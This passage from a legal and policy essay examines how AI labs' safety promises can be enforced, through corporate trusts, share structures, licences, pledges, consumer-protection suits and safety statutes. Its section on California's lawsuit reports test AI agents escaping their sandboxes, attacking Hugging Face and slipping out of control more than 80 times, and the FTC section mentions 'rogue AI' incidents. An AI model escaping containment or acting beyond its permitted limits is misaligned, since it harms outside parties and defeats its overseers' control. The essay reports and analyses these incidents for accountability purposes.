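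The case also shows why a gradual change is hard to challenge. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in 2020 and proposed to end the non-profit's control in 2024. A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, since the non-profit was still in charge, but waiting until the harm was obvious meant risking the deadline to sue.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

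The directors of an ordinary company may feel obliged to accept a high enough offer, whoever makes it. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, he said, refusing such a high price would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

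Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each interest gets. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would approve it. A board that favoured profit in nine decisions out of ten could probably still show that it had balanced the three interests each time.

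Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. People harmed by the company's products may have other claims, but they cannot sue to enforce its public benefit commitment.

Two per cent of OpenAI was worth $10 billion in October 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion. Those who hold that much include the Foundation, which can already replace the directors, and large investors, who would usually be suing to reduce their own profits. Anthropic's listing greatly lowered the threshold for suing its directors. At the offer price of $83, a shareholder would need about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million. Anthropic's employees may be the most likely plaintiffs, since their average holding is far larger, though some of it may not be in shares that count. They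 would still have to sue their own employer and persuade a judge that its balancing was indefensible.

Anthropic thought PBC status was too weak. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors to consider the public but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic created the trust to fill this gap.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of the company's five directors, and the number they elected was due to rise in stages to three. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reproduces the plan, which also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain important decisions. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

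Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic gave its seven founders a second special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
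| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in Anthropic, but they would not lose control by doing so, because the Class F vote does not depend on how many other shares they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to cast this vote, it follows the split among Class A votes. The vote lapses when their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

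Many accounts say that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the shareholders elect three. Ortutay adds that the trust nominates the fourth of its directors but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are expected to control that committee, and one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Stock-exchange rules would normally require the committee to consist of independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

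Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day 17 per cent above the IPO price, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The new shareholders got almost no power, since even a hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the vote. This should protect Anthropic from the kind of takeover that drives amoral drift.

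Suppliers without votes can still put pressure on Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting stock. But suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to influence Anthropic's decisions.

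### If the trust and the founders disagreed

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it in March, and the trustees think it needs three more months of safety work.

At first the founders get their way. Management decides when to release a product, and the filing gives the trustees no role in daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can advise and ask the directors they elected to take up the matter.

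The board could then order a delay. If every director sided with whoever elected them, the vote would be three against three, and the seventh director would decide. Directors do not have to vote that way, because their legal duty is to the company, not the trust. An empty seat would also change the result. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's seats was vacant in October and that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Under that rule, a board split evenly between the two camps would have released the model.

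If the seventh director and one of the trust's three directors side with the founders, the founders win five votes to two. The trustees can replace their own director, but the founders would still win four to three, because the trustees cannot remove the seventh director without the committee's consent. Finding a replacement would also take time, and the model might be on sale by then.

If the seventh director sides with the trustees, they win four to three, and the founders would find it hard to reverse the vote. Their 50.1 per cent lets them replace only the three directors they already control, and dismissing the seventh requires the trust to act.

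The founders might then try to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing this if the employees agree. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trustees. But they also own a lot of stock, and a long fight between the trust and the founders would probably lower the share price.

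So the founders win unless the seventh director opposes them, and even then they may be able to appeal to the staff. The founders could also threaten to leave, which is roughly how OpenAI's staff defeated its board.

The trust should become more powerful as the founders depart. Once their share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups elected in different years, so an outsider could not replace all of the shareholders' directors at once. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They would depend on others to judge whether a model is safe, though they may be excellent judges of whether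 a chief executive is honest.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Independent guardians have a much longer record at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and brand integrity. Most of the board's members chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

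The arrangement worked fairly quietly for two decades while Ben & Jerry's campaigned on issues such as climate change and same-sex marriage. These campaigns probably cost Unilever little and may have helped sell ice cream.

The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever faced a backlash from investors and several American states. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, a judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December.

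In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of stopping it from speaking publicly about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever denied acting improperly. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying Ben & Jerry's had lost its independence.

Unilever separated its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's and the obligations to its board. Magnum said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, and it introduced a nine-year limit on board membership that ruled out her and two others. Magnum presented this as good governance, and term limits are common, but the change also removed the person who had led the fight against Unilever.

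The Ben & Jerry's guardians lost influence even though their agreement should have been strong by the durability test. It was a contract, it bound a successor, and the guardians could sue. But the owner ran the business and could act first, so they could only complain to a court afterwards. Anthropic's trust has an important advantage because it helps choose the directors who supervise the chief executive. It has a similar weakness, though, because the people it is meant to check have a say over who fills the seventh seat.

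### Too much protection, or too little?

Large investors have long objected to arrangements that let a few people control a company without owning most of it, because shareholders then cannot replace bad managers. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. The trustees answer mainly to one another and lose no money if they make an expensive mistake.

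Insulating a company's overseers from shareholders can also hurt the mission. In 2023, OpenAI's directors held no shares and did not have to consult anyone before they fired Altman. A board that had to win over shareholders might have explained itself better and survived the revolt. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

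The financial evidence does not clearly support the investors' complaint. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, so their shares may have done well for reasons unrelated to control.

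Other critics think such guardians are too weak. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* prompted a debate about whether the trust might be ineffective by design. loops complains that by October 2026 Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can choose. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

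Both complaints can be true because the trust's main power, replacing directors, is too severe for a dispute about three months of testing. Trustees who try it may provoke a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced, so they are likely to save it for an emergency, when it may be too slow. Smaller powers would be easier to use. OpenAI's safety committee can halt one release without dismissing anybody, and since 2026 Anthropic's trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Giving the trust a similar power to delay a single model would probably improve safety more than another board seat would.

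### Does the structure change what labs do?

Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. She concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. She argues this is because AI is so expensive that every lab needs investors, regardless of its charter.

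Much of the record supports her. Google was an ordinary corporation when it dropped its weapons ban. OpenAI narrowed its military ban while under a non-profit's control. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation when it withdrew its rule to pause, and its policy required the board to consult the trust first.

Anthropic's refusal to lift its last two limits on military use is the main counterexample, since the company lost its Pentagon business as a result. Another is its decision, soon after the listing, to delay its next model. "All" and "ultimately" are therefore too strong. But these cases do not show that the corporate structure caused either decision. Dario Amodei announced the refusal, and there is no public sign that the trust had to push him. Google, which had no trust and no public benefit in its charter, gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees protested.

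OpenAI's structure mattered when the company tried to change it. OpenAI had planned to end its non-profit's control of the company, but it needed two attorneys general not to object. It ended up leaving the non-profit in control, with a stake worth roughly $130 billion and a committee that can halt a release. Public officials could bargain to protect the mission because OpenAI had started as a charity. They could not have done so at Google, which could rewrite its AI Principles without anyone's permission, and probably could not do so at Anthropic.

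Comparing three companies cannot separate the effect of a structure from that of the people who chose it. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust, and might behave much the same without one. OpenAI is a better test in this respect because Altman has led it under more than one structure. Its main retreats on openness and military work came before 2025, while the non-profit had full control and investors' returns were still capped. The later conversion to a PBC therefore cannot explain those retreats, which the older, stricter structure did not prevent.

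## Which outside rules and contracts make a promise enforceable?

Outsiders' rights are most secure over what a lab has already released, such as a model under an open-source licence. Contracts and some public pledges can also bind a lab if someone with the right to sue is willing to do so. Consumer-protection law and the new AI safety statutes mainly require a lab to be truthful about its safety policy and to follow it while it is in force, but they seldom stop the lab from replacing it with a weaker one.

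### Licences that a company cannot take back

Redis is a database program that many websites use to fetch data quickly. For years it came under the BSD licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. In 2018 the company behind it, then called Redis Labs, tightened the terms on some add-ons but assured users that the core program would always keep its BSD licence. It broke that promise in March 2024 by barring cloud companies from selling Redis as a service, from version 7.4 on, unless they made a deal with the company or published the source code of their whole service.

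The change did not affect the versions users already had, so they did not need to go to court. Within days, several long-standing contributors copied the last BSD version and began developing it under a new name, Valkey. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took in Valkey with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In May 2025 Redis began offering an open-source licence again, starting with version 8, probably partly because of competition from Valkey.

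An open-source licence is easy to rely on because users don't have to sue to enforce it; they can cite it as a defence if they are sued. The BSD licence, unlike the Apache licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, doesn't include the word "irrevocable", so lawyers could argue that its permission can be withdrawn. Redis, however, left its old versions under the BSD licence when it changed the terms for later ones.

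An open-source licence does not require the code's owner to release the next version openly. But a company that shares ownership of the code can lose the freedom to close later versions. Thousands of people own parts of Linux, and its licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms, so no company could close it without getting their consent or replacing their work. HashiCorp asked outside contributors to Terraform, its cloud-management tool, to sign agreements giving it broad rights to their code, which let it move Terraform to a more restrictive licence in August 2023.

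Under HashiCorp's new licence, each version automatically becomes open source four years after its release, and the company cannot take that promise back. An AI lab could do the same by releasing weights under a licence that allows only research use for the first year and commercial use after that. Users would already have the weights when the date arrived, so they would not need the lab's cooperation. A promise to publish the weights in a year is much weaker, because the lab would still have the only copy.

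Copying the last open version helps less with AI than with ordinary software. Valkey's developers could read the code and improve it at a modest cost. People who have gpt-oss can adapt it, but they would need a lot of computing power and their own training data to build a good successor.

### Patent pledges

Someone trying to enforce a public pledge in an American court usually argues that it was a contract or invokes *promissory estoppel*. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return, which is hard to find in a blog post addressed to the public. Promissory estoppel can enforce a one-sided promise, but the person suing must show that they reasonably relied on it. An engineer who built a product on a technology because the rest of the industry used it may struggle to show this if they never read the pledge, even if others adopted the technology because of it.

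Contreras's market reliance theory is meant to fill this gap. It borrows from American securities law, under which investors who sue over a false statement do not each have to prove that they read it, because the statement affected the price they all paid. Under his theory, a court would presume that everyone in a market had relied on a pledge unless the patent owner proved otherwise. The theory is still a proposal, so a firm that depends on a pledge today should keep a record of having read it.

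Careful wording can prevent some of these problems. In 2013 Google pledged not to sue over the use of ten patents in open-source software. It wrote that the pledge was legally binding, that Google could withdraw it only from parties that asserted their own patents against the company, and that any buyer of the patents would have to accept the same terms. These terms address most of the gaps that MBHB found in OpenAI's later pledge.

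It is easier to argue that someone relied on a patent pledge than on a safety promise. A manufacturer can show a court the factory it built because of a patent pledge. Members of the public usually haven't acted on a lab's promise to pause dangerous work, even though the promise protects them. An employee who turned down another job because of the promise, or a donor who gave money because of it, might have a better case.

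### Promises to standards bodies

Companies that help write a technical standard often promise to license their patents on fair terms to anyone who uses it. Courts have let firms that were not party to such promises enforce them. Motorola had promised two standards bodies that it would license its Wi-Fi and video patents on reasonable terms. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products such as the Xbox, which Microsoft estimated would cost it more than $4 billion a year. A federal judge in Seattle put the fair price at about $1.8 million a year. In 2013 a jury awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million for breach of contract, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2015.

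Google bought Motorola's phone business, including these patents, during the case, and Motorola was still bound by its promise. The promise is at greater risk when patents are sold alone, as the long dispute over National Semiconductor's Ethernet promise showed. Since 2013 the European telecoms standards body ETSI has treated licensing promises as binding on later owners. In case a court disagrees, it also requires sellers to write the promise into the sale contract and to bind the buyer to do the same at the next sale.

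Motorola got a valuable place in the standard in return for its promise, and Microsoft had the money and a strong reason to sue. AI labs could try to reproduce these conditions by making written safety promises to an industry body and letting one another enforce them. A lab that fears careless rivals would then have a reason to hold them to their promises. But an agreement among competitors to delay products could break competition law, so the labs would probably need a government's approval first.

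### Conditions attached to money

A funder can make data sharing a condition of its grant. Since January 2023, NIH has required applicants whose research will produce scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes a term of the award. A researcher who ignores the plan may lose funding or find it harder to get the next grant.

The threat of losing future grants works on a university laboratory that applies for them every few years, but it works much less well on a spinout that has moved on to private investors. Funders can also bargain with companies they do not fund, as NIH did with DuPont over the OncoMouse, but only if they have something the company wants.

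Some funders buy shares and write their conditions into the investment. In 2019 the Gates Foundation invested $55 million in the German company BioNTech to support work on HIV and tuberculosis. BioNTech agreed to make the resulting products affordable in poor countries. If it defaulted, the foundation could require it to buy back the shares or find another buyer. Repaying a fixed sum might ruin a start-up but would be a minor expense after a successful product, while buying back shares at market value costs more as the company's value grows. Public bodies that lend computing power to AI researchers could ask for similar terms.

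### California's case against OpenAI

Consumer-protection law punishes businesses for misleading people rather than enforcing promises as such, so a safety promise becomes relevant when a company says it is doing something that it is not. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it does not have to find a person who relied on the statement, a requirement that defeats many claims based on pledges.

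On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim. The first is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards. The second, which doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, is that its testing is a *public nuisance*, an activity that unreasonably endangers the community.

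According to the complaint, OpenAI's misleading statements were assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in "sandboxes", closed environments secure enough to stop a model from causing damage outside. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If that argument succeeds, the state will have used as evidence a document that only OpenAI's managers could previously enforce.

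OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The company also said it takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If other labs have also lost control of their agents, that may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI described its monitoring inaccurately.

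OpenAI has better arguments. It could say that its statements described goals, or applied only to models it had released. It could also say that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of how the company tests unreleased models, so the statements did not matter to customers. An older case limits OpenAI's ability to call the statements general commentary. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions in factories that made its shoes, and an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same California law. Nike said its statements were part of a public debate and protected by the Constitution. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, which gets less protection, partly because Nike was addressing its customers about its own business. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

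Bonta is seeking an order to make the testing safer. According to Headwaters Wire, he also wants the defendants to surrender profits and each pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would be $400,000. If a judge instead counted every misleading message, the total would be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, counted in this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

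An attorney general can also demand evidence that researchers and journalists cannot get. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's answers to Bonta's office. But according to the complaint, the company otherwise supplied mostly public information and heavily edited messages, so even a state may struggle to get the records it needs.

### Other states and private groups

Several states had already used similar laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida wants the court to make OpenAI comply with the state's deceptive practices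 law and to declare the marketing of ChatGPT a public nuisance. The same month, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation, and New York demanded documents including OpenAI's internal policies, as Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. These cases are mostly about harm to OpenAI's own users. California's case is unusual because the main victim was another business that had not bought anything from OpenAI's test models.

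Private groups can also sue under California's law, but the conditions are stricter. Since 2004 they have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, though the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice. They cannot collect civil penalties. In November 2026 four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together, asking only for an injunction.

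Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the companies' warnings instead of their reassurances. For example, it quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. It is fair to use a public statement this way, but doing so gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such frankness. Together, the two California lawsuits suggest that a lab could face trouble whether it describes its work as safe or unsafe.

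### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It began looking into the AI labs in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

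OpenAI said it would engage constructively, and Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no public reply from Anthropic. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is gathering evidence and may decide that neither company broke the law.

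The FTC usually cannot fine a company for deceiving people the first time. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A lab that settled with the FTC might therefore have much firmer duties than before, because it could no longer rewrite the terms alone.

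In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, an FTC official also warned both companies by letter that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale. The companies would need users' clear consent before changing how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data collected later, the letter only recommended letting users opt out. As with an open-source licence, people had a stronger claim to what the old promise already covered than to the same treatment in future. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of some uses.

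A company can avoid such claims by openly withdrawing a promise first, as Anthropic did with its rule to pause, or by wording it vaguely. A regulator can check a claim of continuous monitoring against the facts, but not a claim to care deeply about safety. Enforcement also depends on who holds office. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which sets demands for AI companies. A lab in dispute with the administration may therefore doubt that the agency is acting independently.

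### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how well they follow the framework. The ban on false statements resembles consumer law but does not require the state to show that any customer was likely to be misled. It does not apply to statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

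Amendments have made New York's RAISE Act similar to California's law, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this, which includes writing a safety framework and giving it to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

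| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must inform the AI Office and still reduce systemic risks |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
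| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |

Suppose a lab's framework under California's SB 53 says that it will not release a model with dangerous hacking skills until outside testers approve the safeguards. On 1 March the lab deletes that rule. On 2 March it releases such a model, and on 30 March it publishes the new text, explaining that outside testing took too long. The lab has probably complied with SB 53. It would have to publish a report with the model saying how far outsiders were involved in assessing it, so the public might notice the change, but only once the model was on sale. Requiring labs to give notice before a weaker rule takes effect would give critics and employees time to object.

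The American laws also make a detailed framework riskier for a company than a thin one, because each extra promise is one more it could break. Anthropic's decision to meet the California law with a separate, less detailed document is consistent with this incentive. The EU has less of this problem because a lab with a very weak framework could still fail the AI Act's own test.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier illustration, keeping a promise cost a lab $50 million in lost profit, so even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would hardly change its decision. For the same conduct, a company with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. The American laws may still have some effect through publicity and by protecting employees who report dangers.

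*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls voluntary lab commitments the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements it studied, and gives its highest grade for accountability to the FDA's regime for medical devices that use AI. The FDA can see evidence about a device before it goes on sale, make the manufacturer justify it, and withdraw permission afterwards. Under SB 53, the state can see a lab's framework and punish the lab for breaking it, but cannot reject the framework as too weak or keep the model off the market. The paper notes that most of these devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still evaluate, which would be much harder with a general-purpose model.

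A change of owner can take a model outside the American laws. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that buys a powerful model's weights would not have to publish a framework under SB 53, provided it is not part of a larger group. Congress could also override the state laws. Barmann reports that a comprehensive federal AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November.

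The table applies the durability test to the four tools, separating the kinds of pledge and contract because their answers differ.

| Tool | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Binds a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrevocable grant:** open-source licence | Nobody, for versions already released; the owner, for later ones | Users, as a defence | They keep the right to use and adapt their copies | Yes, for versions already released |
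| **Pledge:** public patent promise | Often the maker, unless the wording rules it out | Firms that relied on it, if a court agrees | A defence against a lawsuit, sometimes damages | Uncertain without a clause in the sale contract |
| **Contract:** promise to a standards body | The patent owner, usually only for future standards | Firms that use the standard; occasionally the FTC | A licence on fair terms, damages | Usually, though later owners may dispute it |
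| **Contract:** funder's condition | The funder and the recipient together | The funder | Loss of funding, repayment, sale of shares | Only if the successor takes it on |
| **Consumer-protection law** | Legislatures change the law; the company can change its claims | Attorneys general, the FTC and some private groups | Court orders, penalties, repayment | Yes, for claims it repeats and some promises about existing customers |
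| **Safety statute:** SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Legislatures change the law; the company can rewrite its framework | State attorneys general | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | Only if the successor is itself a large developer |
| **Safety statute:** EU AI Act, with its code | EU legislators change the law; the company can revise its framework within it | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of revenue, limits on sales | Yes, if it supplies the model in the EU |
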